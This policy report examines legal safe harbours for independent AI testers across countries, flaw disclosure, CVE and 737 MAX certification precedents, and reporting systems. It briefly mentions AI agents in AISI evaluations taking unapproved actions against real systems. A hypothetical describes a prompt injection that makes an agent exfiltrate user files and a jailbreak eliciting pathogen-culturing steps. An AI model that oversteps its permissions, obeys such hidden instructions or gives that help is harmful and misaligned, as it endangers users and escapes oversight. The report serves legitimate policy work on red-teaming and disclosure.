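For now, researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. One who had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation raised the legal problem with a senior police officer, who said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. That may well be true, but an insurer or an employer's lawyer is unlikely to accept that assurance. The Record reports that some British firms already route sensitive work through other countries.

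Some members of Parliament have tried to make the government at least review whether a defence is needed. In a Commons committee in February 2026, the opposition's Ben Spencer proposed a clause that would require ministers to do this within a year, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). A cross-party group in the Lords proposed a similar amendment, which would also require ministers to look at how other countries handle the problem. By early September, the Lords committee had not reached the amendment and had one sitting left.

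This matters if Britain is to be the third-country host. AISI's testers have permission because they work by agreement with the developers. A British academic who wanted to check AISI's results independently would have no such agreement and would currently have less legal protection than an American colleague.

### The European Union

The EU has no common safe harbour for researchers, and each member state decides what its prosecutors can charge. The CyberUp Campaign, a British coalition that includes politicians and industry groups, lists Belgium, France, Germany, Malta and Portugal among the places that protect researchers better than Britain does, along with Australia, Hong Kong and the United States. SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026) reports that the campaign is especially keen on Portugal, which recently added an exemption to its cybercrime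 law for public-interest cyber security research. The campaign wants to embarrass British ministers, so it has a reason to overstate how well other countries protect researchers. Nor does its list show whether those countries protect people who test AI models.

Latvia's attempt shows how hard such a law is to write. In July 2026 its defence ministry published a draft that would let people probe the systems of important service providers and critical infrastructure. They could do only what was necessary to find, verify and report a vulnerability, and could not overburden the system or endanger its security, data or operation. Organisations that received a report would have to fix the problem and notify the national cyber authority, and they could not use restrictive terms to take away the right to probe. These obligations on organisations go further than anything American researchers have.

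But the operative text doesn't mention the researcher's intentions. A careful researcher could follow every rule and still lose protection because a fragile system crashed. *Policy Pulse* objects that researchers can control what they do but not how somebody else's system responds. The ministry's explanatory note also tells researchers not to act unless they are certain it is safe, and forbids them to use a vulnerability to check its impact. The draft doesn't change the criminal law. The ministry argues in the note that research within the rules would not be a crime, but prosecutors and courts don't have to agree. About a month before the consultation opened, Latvian police started criminal proceedings against Elvis Strazdiņš, a security expert who had publicly analysed a breach.

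The ministry's approach has some merit, because a computer outage harms a hospital just as much when the person responsible meant well. *Policy Pulse* suggests a compromise in which the law would require good intent, and a harmful effect would count against researchers unless they could show that they had acted properly.

A rule based on effects would be especially hard for AI testers to satisfy, because they often can't know what an agent will do until they run it. In July 2026 agents in AISI's own evaluations took 19 unapproved actions against real systems, and AISI is far better equipped to contain agents than a student would be. The Latvian draft also covers only the systems of organisations that the country's cybersecurity law regulates, so it probably wouldn't protect a tester who attacks a model on a Californian company's servers.

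A country can also protect researchers while handling their reports badly. Germany is on CyberUp's list, but a ministry draft from July 2026 would require its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, to pass vulnerabilities to the foreign intelligence service, including unfixed ones. Researchers report to the BSI because its job is defence. If the draft became law, a German host would have trouble persuading a foreign developer that reports would be used only to repair the model.

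### What companies promise

A developer can give researchers some protection without new legislation. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, published a standard promise that companies can make to AI researchers. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), a company that adopts the promise agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, and make limited exceptions to its terms of service. The company also agrees to support the researcher if someone else pursues a claim over the authorized research.

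No company can waive criminal law, but the usual hacking offence is *unauthorized* access, so a company that gives permission in advance may leave prosecutors without an offence to charge. Many countries build their hacking laws around the same idea, so a good company promise can protect researchers in more countries than a national safe harbour can.

A developer's permission to test its AI doesn't extend to other people's property. HackerOne's framework applies only to systems that the developer owns or controls. If a tester hijacks an AI agent and the agent then breaks into an online shop, the developer's permission doesn't cover the break-in.

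Governments can encourage these promises. In July 2026, agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published joint advice on running a disclosure programme, including template safe-harbour wording, according to *Policy Pulse*. The template protects people who make a good-faith effort to comply with the rules, a standard that is easier to meet than Latvia's. But the advice is voluntary, so a company that would rather not hear from outsiders can ignore it.

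A promise not to sue researchers also doesn't guarantee them access. OpenAI and Google now restrict some of their strongest cyber capabilities to users they have vetted, through programmes called Daybreak Blue and Fairwind. Neither company had published its criteria by early September 2026. Researchers they reject cannot test those capabilities, even if a safe harbour protects them from lawsuits.

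Company employees need a different kind of protection because they risk losing their jobs if they report a danger. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on catastrophic risks and report them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protection. California's protection is valuable because employees can see problems that no outsider could find, but it doesn't cover independent researchers, who aren't employees of the developer.

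### Powers over developers

The EU has the strongest legal right of access to models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Office can evaluate a model and request access to do so, and the European Commission, which the Office is part of, can fine a developer that refuses. Neither AISI nor the US centre has a comparable power.

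Events in the months before that date show why the Office wanted it. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a limited group because the model could find software vulnerabilities. The Office talked to the company but had not obtained access by May. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber-capable model of its own around the same time. Europe's regulators therefore had only the access that each company chose to give them.

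A Commission spokesperson said that once the new powers began, the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary. The Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, was more careful. She told the European Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU. That condition matters because a company that hasn't put a model on the European market can argue that the Office has no right to examine it. The power should work well for a model that Europeans already use, but it is less certain to work for one still inside an American laboratory, when testing could do the most good.

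The Office also needs staff who can test models. Officials there reportedly considered it understaffed and lacking the authority to handle a major crisis. If they are right, a legal right to examine a model may be less useful in practice than AISI's voluntary agreements, at least for now.

American states have mostly chosen to make developers disclose their safety practices. CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, a set of voluntary international commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All contain roughly the same measures for developers, who should assess a model's dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, and write and publish a safety framework. New York's bill also originally required third-party evaluation, but that requirement met fierce opposition and did not appear in the version the governor signed. California legislators added a similar duty to S.B. 53 in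 July 2025 and later removed it. Developers in both states only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois is the exception among the states that have approved such a bill, since its S.B. 315 requires an outside audit.

A user in Lisbon can read the safety framework that California requires a company to publish, but has to trust the company's description of its own tests.

Duties to report incidents also vary. New York gives developers 72 hours. California and the EU's code set deadlines by severity. California's usual limit is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The laws differ more in the harms they are meant to prevent. The American bills define catastrophic risk by very high thresholds, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights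 and harm to the environment. A model that helped to blackmail a few thousand people might fall outside the American definitions but could be a serious matter under EU rules. The EU's separate rules for reporting vulnerabilities in digital products mostly concern conventional software.

The duties in these laws begin when a developer has an incident to report, and a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone usually doesn't count as one. Under most of them, a company that receives a well-documented warning from an outside researcher has no specific duty to answer it.

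The federal government has asked for cooperation instead of requiring it. The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary testing framework, which the White House finished in early August and discussed privately with the companies but did not publish. Press reports say the framework gives the US centre a 30-day window to test closed models for cyber abilities before release, and leaves out open-weight models. If so, open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, would get the least government testing beforehand. Outsiders also can't check whether participating companies are keeping to the terms.

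The same order also calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. According to *Policy Pulse*, it would check the software vulnerabilities that AI tools find and coordinate the repairs. This differs somewhat from the clearinghouse for flaws that researchers want, and someone who found a way to make the AI itself misbehave might still have nowhere to report it.

The export controls that the US government used against Anthropic the same month were compulsory, but export-control law governs who may have a technology and gives evaluators no right to inspect it.

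Congress could change this, but none of the bills before it that would regulate frontier developers had become law by early December 2026. The most drastic is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new cabinet-level regulator was in place, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. *Policy Pulse* warns that bills built around dangerous capabilities have previously covered the tools researchers use to demonstrate flaws. Whether that happens again depends on the definitions, but restraining developers would not justify deterring their independent testers.

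### A researcher in Lisbon

Suppose a researcher in Lisbon buys an ordinary account from a San Francisco company and spends two weeks attacking its model. She finds that a hidden instruction can make the company's agent send a user's files to a stranger, and she tests this only on her own files. She also finds a prompt that gets the model to explain how to culture a pathogen. Halfway through the two weeks, the company bans her account, and she opens a second one to finish. She reports both flaws to the company privately. After three months without a reply, she publishes a summary.

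She has done all of this from one desk, but several authorities could take an interest.

| Who could act | On what basis | What might protect her |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese prosecutors | Portugal's cybercrime law | The exemption for public-interest cyber security research |
| US federal prosecutors | The CFAA | The 2022 charging policy |
| Californian prosecutors | California's computer-crime law | Their own discretion, since the federal policy doesn't bind them |
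| Prosecutors in a country where the company keeps its servers | That country's hacking law | A local safe harbour, if there is one |
| The company | Its terms of service, the CFAA and California's equivalent | The company's own safe harbour, if it has adopted one |

In Portugal her position looks fairly good. The stolen-files attack is clearly cyber security research, so she could rely on the exemption if she met its conditions. The pathogen prompt fits less well, because the model's explanation is dangerous but doesn't make anyone's computer less secure. But the prompt may not be hacking at all, since she used an account she had paid for and typed into the box provided.

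In the United States, the federal charging policy should cover the stolen-files attack, and a prosecutor is unlikely to take up the case. Under the Copyright Office's reading of Section 1201, neither the jailbreak nor the second account violates that law. But the second account weakens her position under the CFAA, since the company had already told her to stay away. The policy also gives her no defence if the company sues. A judge could find that she broke her contract without deciding whether she had hacked anything. If she counts as a consumer, EU rules may let her insist on a Portuguese court for the contract claim, so she wouldn't need to hire a Californian lawyer for it.

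If the servers are in another EU country, its prosecutors might claim that the access took place there. Evidence has also been easier to get across borders since August 2026, when an EU regulation began letting judicial authorities in one member state order covered service providers in another to preserve or produce data. *Policy Pulse* notes that a vulnerability report could become evidence in a criminal case this way, and that the regulation doesn't create a safe harbour.

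Each of these protections is one party's decision about its own powers, so it doesn't bind the others. Portugal's parliament can decriminalise her conduct in Portugal, but it can't amend the CFAA. The US Justice Department has no power to restrain prosecutors in Lisbon or Sacramento, only its own. The company can give up only its own claims, which leaves those of a website that its agent damaged during her tests. She would be completely safe only if they all agreed, and no treaty makes them recognise each other's safe harbours.

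A Portuguese exemption might still help a researcher in Portugal who faces an American charge. Countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, so Portugal may have grounds to refuse if it doesn't consider her research a crime. That protects her while she stays in Portugal, but if she travels to the United States to present her findings at a security conference, she is relying on the American charging policy again.

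The Lisbon researcher's report also does little to oblige anyone to act. She can send a copy to Portugal's cybersecurity authorities or the AI Office, but neither can repair the model. The AI Office could investigate because of the report, and might then demand access to the model. California would require the company to report a critical safety incident caused by the flaw, but not the researcher's discovery alone.

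A clearinghouse would help the researcher reach the company and perhaps get an answer, but it would not make her testing legal, whichever country hosted it. The most useful additional protection would probably be clear advance authorization from the company, which would settle the contract claim and weaken most of the criminal ones in both Portugal and California. The United States could require frontier developers to give that authorization to good-faith testers of any nationality. Portugal could ask the same of companies that sell there, but it would have a much harder time making a San Francisco company agree unless the rest of the EU joined in.

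## Precedents from software vulnerabilities and aircraft certification

Software security has had a body much like the proposed clearinghouse since 1988, and aviation regulators have relied on each other's tests for even longer. In both fields, the United States did much of the work that other countries depended on. The aviation arrangement ran into serious trouble in 2019 and the software one in 2025, and other countries responded by doing more of the work themselves.

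### How a software flaw gets its number

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Within weeks DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon so that experts would be easier to reach in the next emergency. This became CERT/CC, which normally publishes a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the vendors have a fix. The deadline is CERT/CC's main source of influence over vendors, because it can't order them to do anything.

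By the late 1990s, different security products used different names for the same flaw, so a customer with two scanners couldn't easily tell whether the scanners had found two problems or the same one twice. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a common list in January 1999, and MITRE launched it as CVE that September with 321 entries. An entry is little more than a number and a short description. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software.

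A flaw usually gets its number in five steps.

1. The finder reports the flaw to the company that makes the software, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. One of them requests a number from a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation with permission to issue them. Many big software companies are numbering authorities for their own products. If none covers the product, the finder can ask MITRE, which acts as the authority of last resort, through the forms on MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program*.
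3. The authority reserves a number. Everyone working on the repair can now refer to the flaw by it, but the public entry stays empty.
4. When the flaw becomes public, ideally together with a fix, the authority fills in the entry.
5. Others add to it. NIST's National Vulnerability Database scores how severe the flaw is, and security companies program their scanners to look for the affected software.

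"Roots" recruit and train the numbering authorities and settle their disputes. Top-level roots sit above the roots, and until late 2026 the only two were CISA and MITRE.

Much of the numbering therefore already happens outside the United States. *The Global Cyber Vulnerability Database Cannot Run on Unstable Funding* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, reported more than 450 authorised organisations from 40 countries. By May 2026, ENISA counted 510 from 42 countries. But they all depended on a central operation that MITRE ran under one contract with the US Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

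### The contract that nearly lapsed

On 15 April 2025 MITRE announced that its contract to run the CVE programme would expire the next day. A MITRE spokesperson told The Record that if the contract expired, the programme would add no new entries and its website would eventually go offline, although old entries would remain available elsewhere. According to MeriTalk, MITRE also warned the CVE board that a break in service would harm national databases, security tools and emergency response. That night, CISA extended the contract for 11 months.

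A week later, CISA said the problem had been administrative rather than financial, according to *CVE* by CERT-EU, which protects the computers of the EU's own institutions. If CISA is right, an administrative problem in one American department nearly stopped a service used worldwide.

The contract looks safer now. CSO Online (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated it, and that CVE appeared to have moved from competing for leftover money to a protected line in CISA's budget. But MITRE has repeatedly refused to show the contract to a CVE board member. The board is mostly advisory, and MITRE has the final say over operations. The government has not answered a freedom-of-information request for the contract, which one person close to the programme called "a mystery contract with a mystery number". ENISA, whose own work depends on CVE, told CSO Online that it could not see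 the funding arrangements.

Some members of Congress want to put the CVE programme into law. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who used to work at CISA, explains their proposal on the blog of the security company runZero. CISA would replace MITRE as the programme's operator, and the board would have at most 15 members. CISA's director would appoint most of them but could remove them only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty. CVE's funding would no longer expire at the end of the year, and foreign governments could contribute. The proposal was an amendment to the annual defence bill, but on 30 June 2026 the House rejected the rule for debating that bill, so members couldn't vote on the amendment then.

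Beardsley likes much of the plan but worries that other countries will go their own way if CVE openly becomes a function of the US government. Yet foreigners cooperate readily with NASA and the American weather agency, as Beardsley also notes, perhaps because few governments suspect a weather forecast of serving American interests.

A host can also fail while it is still operating. The National Vulnerability Database had 13,000 unprocessed flaws in February 2024 and more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*. The inspector general blamed management. The official summary of the Commerce Department OIG's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that NIST neither cleared the backlog nor kept up with new submissions. NIST also houses the US centre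 that tests AI models. The database and the centre have different staff and jobs, so the backlog is weak evidence about the centre, but foreign governments that might rely on the centre should probably ask how it would cope with a similar surge in work.

### One catalogue or several

Several alternatives appeared or became better known after April 2025. Some CVE board members set up the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that hoped to take over the programme and get funding from more than one government. ENISA opened the European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD), though not really in reaction to the scare, since CERT-EU points out that a 2023 EU directive already required it. Luxembourg's national incident-response centre, CIRCL, launched GCVE, in which each participating organisation issues its own numbers without asking a central body. Existing CVE numbers still work in GCVE.

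Whether such efforts make the world safer depends on what they duplicate. Copies of the published entries cost little and cause no confusion. *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, proposes that south-east Asian countries keep mirrored databases, because Singapore is too small to find enough flaws for a useful catalogue of its own. But a mirror can't issue new CVE numbers, which would have been the first thing to stop in April 2025. Continuing to issue them requires organisations abroad with the authority to do so and a system that works when MITRE's doesn't.

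A separate numbering scheme would give a country the most independence but cause the most confusion. If a hospital's scanner uses European numbers and the supplier's warning uses American ones, someone has to match the two before the hospital knows it is at risk. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, thinks a catalogue loses almost all its usefulness once it starts to fragment, according to CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program*. That seems too strong while the catalogues cross-reference each other, as they do now. It would be closer to the truth if governments wrote rival numbers into their laws. CSO Online reported early talks about amending an EU law to refer to an identifier that ENISA manages instead of CVE.

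ENISA has gained a larger role in CVE, becoming a numbering authority in 2024 and a root in 2025. It then applied to become a top-level root, which would let it help set policy for the whole programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program*. It had that status by early December 2026, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *全球僅三家！歐盟網路安全局獲CVE最高管理權限* (2026). This looks like the best available compromise. European organisations can deal with a European body, everyone keeps using the same CVE numbers, and if the American side failed, ENISA would already know how to do much of the work.

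It is still far from a full backup, because American money pays for MITRE's central operation. Few European organisations have switched, either. In May 2026 ENISA counted more than 90 numbering authorities that could move to it from MITRE. By August only eight had moved, and ENISA had 20 authorities under it in total.

Control is probably a bigger obstacle than money to sharing the burden of CVE. CyberScoop found estimates of CISA's yearly spending on CVE ranging from about $25 million to $60 million, which would be $0.6 million to $1.4 million per country if split equally among the 42 that have numbering authorities. Pete Allor, a co-founder of the CVE Foundation, wants governments to contribute without getting a veto. Leiserson thinks they need a part in governance as well as funding, or they will be tempted to build their own catalogues. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group,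 also asks governments to help both fund and govern the program. Leiserson's view seems more realistic, because a government that pays for a shared catalogue but has no say in it has little reason to prefer it to a national one.

### When governments collect the reports

CVE mostly handles flaws that are public or soon will be, but some governments require companies to report flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

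Since September 2021, China has required a company that learns of a vulnerability in its product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, often before anyone has written a fix. The rules also forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

The fear is that the ministry passes the reports to Chinese intelligence, which can then use the flaws before companies fix them. The Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced a route by which reports could reach bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had said in 2022 that Chinese hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and that the new rules were a likely reason. This evidence is circumstantial. Microsoft could see the attacks but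 not where the attackers had learned of the flaws, and a skilled intelligence service can find many flaws itself. Even without proof, a company has reason to worry about sending its unfixed flaws to a ministry.

The Log4Shell vulnerability was an early test of the rules. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected software, as coordinated disclosure recommends. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Alibaba hadn't written the software, so the 48-hour duty may not have applied. A Chinese researcher who read the news would probably have concluded that it was safer to tell the ministry anyway.

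Western governments keep software flaws for themselves too. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for years before Microsoft learned of it. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April 2017, and a month later others used the tool in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had found the flaw itself, though, rather than ordering a company to hand it over.

The EU's version is narrower than China's. Since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, along with severe security incidents. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes the procedure. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix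 becoming available or, for an incident, within a month of the 72-hour notice. The warning goes through ENISA's website to one national incident-response team, usually in the country of the company's main EU establishment. That team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale.

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Any vulnerability in their products | Vulnerabilities already under attack, and severe incidents |
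| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives it | A national ministry | A national response team, teams in other member states, and ENISA |
| Main safeguard or restriction | Nobody may share unpublished details abroad, except with the maker | The receiving team can delay forwarding in exceptional circumstances |

European manufacturers have to report only vulnerabilities that at least one attacker already knows about, so their reports give a spy less of an advantage than reports under the Chinese rules, but still some. More than 50 security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that dozens of government bodies would get a running list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence agencies could misuse and criminals could steal. The power to delay forwarding reports, mentioned in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), partly answers this objection.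 The German plan to have the BSI pass unfixed vulnerabilities to foreign intelligence would make the rest of the objection harder to dismiss.

The Chinese rule shows how one country's law can damage an AI clearinghouse in another. Suppose a researcher in Shanghai finds an attack that works on both American and Chinese models. If the rule covers AI models, which is not certain, she could write to each developer but could not send the details to a clearinghouse in Pittsburgh or Geneva. Outside researchers can't use the European platform either, because it doesn't yet accept voluntary reports.

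### How well the catalogue fits AI flaws

Numbering AI flaws, like numbering software flaws, would help developers, testers and customers know when they are talking about the same problem. Running such a catalogue doesn't require secret access to a model, and organisations in many countries can share the work. If researchers' reports of AI flaws end up with CERT/CC or a similar American body, the 2025 scare over funding for the CVE programme is a good reason to let organisations elsewhere issue numbers from the start.

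It is less clear what counts as one flaw. A CVE entry normally describes a defect in particular versions of a product, which engineers can fix by changing code. A jailbreak is often a family of phrasings that each work some of the time. The developer may train the model to refuse them and later find that a reworded version gets through. Someone then has to decide whether this is the old flaw or a new one before anyone can say the old one is fixed. Software companies have started to face a milder form of this problem. According to *Policy Pulse*, Cisco now groups related bugs under one "umbrella" entry and gives it the score of the worst bug. An AI catalogue would probably have to do something similar.

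Repairing a model can be easier than repairing ordinary software if the model runs on the developer's servers, since users have nothing to install, but it is close to impossible for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Repairing flaws one at a time is becoming difficult even for ordinary software. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVE entries by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the full year. AI finds many of them. By July, Anthropic's Glasswing programme had turned up 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and over 90% of those that people had checked were real. Some of the volunteers who maintain the projects asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough, according to *Policy Pulse*. An AI clearinghouse could easily have the same trouble. If it can't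 get developers to act, it may mostly add to the list of unfixed flaws.

An AI catalogue would differ from CVE most in its need for secrecy. CVE survived its scare partly because anyone can copy its published entries. But a prompt that gets a model to explain how to culture a pathogen might be dangerous for years, especially if it also works on open-weight models, so copies of it shouldn't be held in 42 countries. CVE's backup arrangements would therefore suit the public part of an AI catalogue but not the most sensitive reports.

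CVE records flaws that somebody has already found. It doesn't test products or certify that they are safe to sell.

### How countries share the certification of aircraft

Aviation is the better comparison for testing before release. Under the international system that grew out of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where a company designs an aircraft is mainly responsible for certifying the design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for Boeing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it for Airbus. The regulator examines the drawings, calculations and test flights, and issues a type certificate if the design meets its standards.

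Other countries then validate the certificate. Before the 737 MAX crashes, they usually accepted most of the first regulator's findings and looked closely only at selected matters, such as unusual features or areas where their own rules differed. Agreements like the one between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, set out how far each would rely on the other's findings. Boeing didn't have to prove the strength of the same wing to dozens of governments, and a country with no aircraft engineers could still let its airlines buy a Boeing with some confidence.

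The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. When Indonesia's regulator accepted the FAA's finding, it was therefore often relying on the judgment of Boeing employees.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the MAX in 2012 as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The FAA approved it in March 2017, and EASA followed the same month. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how it handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials responsible didn't learn how much it had changed, and the pilots' manual didn't explain it.

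On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a failure and let the MAX keep flying. That December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

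Some airlines stopped flying the MAX immediately. China's regulator was the first to order a grounding, on 11 March, and Indonesia's followed the same day. Britain, Australia, Singapore and the EU acted on the 12th. That evening the FAA said it still saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the MAX on the 13th, a few hours after Canada acted, citing satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes.

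| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Approved its return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

Two new Boeing aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, and the FAA had itself estimated that more crashes were likely. As the home regulator, it knew the most, yet it was among the last to act. Its estimate weakens the defense that it was waiting for data while others reacted to a coincidence. China's motives may have been mixed, however, since it was in a trade war with the United States. One case can't show that home regulators are usually too slow, but it is hard to believe that Boeing's importance to the American economy played no part in the FAA's delay.

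Ethiopia lacked the equipment to read the flight recorders, so it sent them to France's accident investigators instead of the American ones. This is a small example of a third-country host working well, helped by international rules that already set out which countries may take part in a crash investigation.

Foreign regulators no longer relied on the FAA alone to approve Boeing's changes. In April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would approve them itself and carry out its own wider review. The FAA also invited nine foreign authorities, including China's, to join a review of the original certification. They reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not examined MCAS as one complete system, partly because Boeing's documents described it in fragments.

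EASA's pilots made their own test flights in September 2020, and the agency approved the 737 MAX's return to service ten weeks after the FAA did. Its conditions differed modestly from the FAA's. It allowed crews to silence a false stall warning that might distract them, and it restricted some precision landings. European checks before 2019 hadn't caught the problem with MCAS, so a second regulator seems to have been most valuable once it had a specific reason to examine the aircraft closely.

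### What an AI regulator could borrow

The home country's regulator was in the best position to understand the MAX, because it could demand documents from Boeing and question its engineers. Other countries saved a lot of effort by using its work. When its judgement failed, they could protect their own passengers within hours without having certified the aircraft themselves. A similar division of labour would be attractive for AI, perhaps with mutual recognition of tests. The importing countries would need enough expertise to notice when something was wrong, and the legal power to stop a product's use without the home country's agreement.

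An AI evaluator could also depend on the company it evaluates, as the FAA depended on Boeing's staff. If the home country's evaluator works mainly from what a company chooses to show it, foreign governments that accept its results are indirectly trusting the company.

But certification works because aircraft designs change slowly. The MAX took five years to approve, and it was a revision of a 1960s design. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and can change the filters or instructions around it at any time. EASA's ten extra weeks were short compared with the 25 years an aircraft might fly. The same delay could take up much of a model's time at the frontier, and the evaluator would then have to start again with the next model.

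Aviation regulators have also agreed on international standards for wings, built up from decades of accidents, and engineers can calculate how much load a wing should bear. No comparable agreement exists on how well a model must resist a jailbreak, or how much help with a cyberattack is too much. A country that accepted another's AI test would often be accepting its opinion about which risks matter, as well as its measurements.

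The balance of power in AI also differs from that in aviation. America and Europe both build large airliners, and each needs the other's approval to sell them, which gives both regulators a reason to take foreign concerns seriously. Apart from its customers, Europe has much less to offer in frontier AI. China has leading models to certify, but American officials would probably be reluctant to accept its certificates.

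Finally, grounding protects people from an aircraft much better than a ban protects them from a model. Once Singapore had closed its airspace to the MAX, no MAX could crash there. If Singapore blocked an AI model that was good at breaking into computers, an attacker in another country could still use it against a Singaporean hospital.

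## What surveys of researchers and reporting channels found

Nobody seems to have studied whether reports of AI flaws fare better in one host country than in another. Research published in the summer of 2026 examines more basic questions, such as whether people who find a flaw have anywhere to report it and whether they dare to. Most of it is small-scale work by people who want the system to change, but it helps show which problems depend on location.

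### Twelve places to report a flaw

Before designing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws or incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run four of them and accept reports only about their own products. The other eight cover any company's AI. CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE run one each, and MITRE's, called ATLAS, collects attacks on AI systems. AVID, AIID and AIAAIC are public databases of AI failures, Mozilla owns the bounty platform 0DIN, and the OECD has a framework for reporting incidents.

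| System | Fields on the form | Allows anonymity | Has a process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, vulnerabilities | 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 53 | No | Yes |
| AVID | 13–19 | No | No |
| 0DIN | 10 | No | Yes |
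| AIID | 19 | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | 10 | No | No |
| OECD | 29 | No | Yes |

The forms range from seven to 53 fields because longer forms give developers more detail, but people are less likely to finish them. Developers need to know which version of a model failed and whether the person was using the developer's website or another company's product built on the model.

Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with other organisations, but developers seldom seem to tell their competitors. Only three systems let reporters stay anonymous. CERT/CC, an American university centre, runs the only one that takes anonymous reports about any company's AI and also coordinates with others, so a tester who wants to stay anonymous and reach several developers at once depends on it.

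American organisations run seven of the eight reporting systems that coordinate with developers on a tester's behalf. The OECD runs the eighth, which isn't open to the public yet, though some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally. The comparison covers the most prominent systems and may have missed smaller ones elsewhere. Still, a tester in Europe or Africa who wants someone else to contact the developers will probably end up reporting to an American organisation.

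### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to connect these systems. Suppose a tester in Nairobi finds that chatbots from three companies can all leak their users' private data in the same way. On FLARE-AI's form, she first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site blocks the report and directs her to the appropriate authorities. Otherwise, her answers determine which questions come next. She has to complete only six fields but can fill in up to 30, including how to reproduce the flaw and when she plans to publish.

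In the eighth and last step, the site suggests where to send the report. It selects the three developers because she named their models, and CERT/CC because the flaw is a security problem. If the flaw has already hurt somebody, the site adds an incident database. The design also allows reports to go to a company's compliance team for her region. She can change the selection before sending the report. Because the report is machine-readable, software can convert it to the format each recipient uses.

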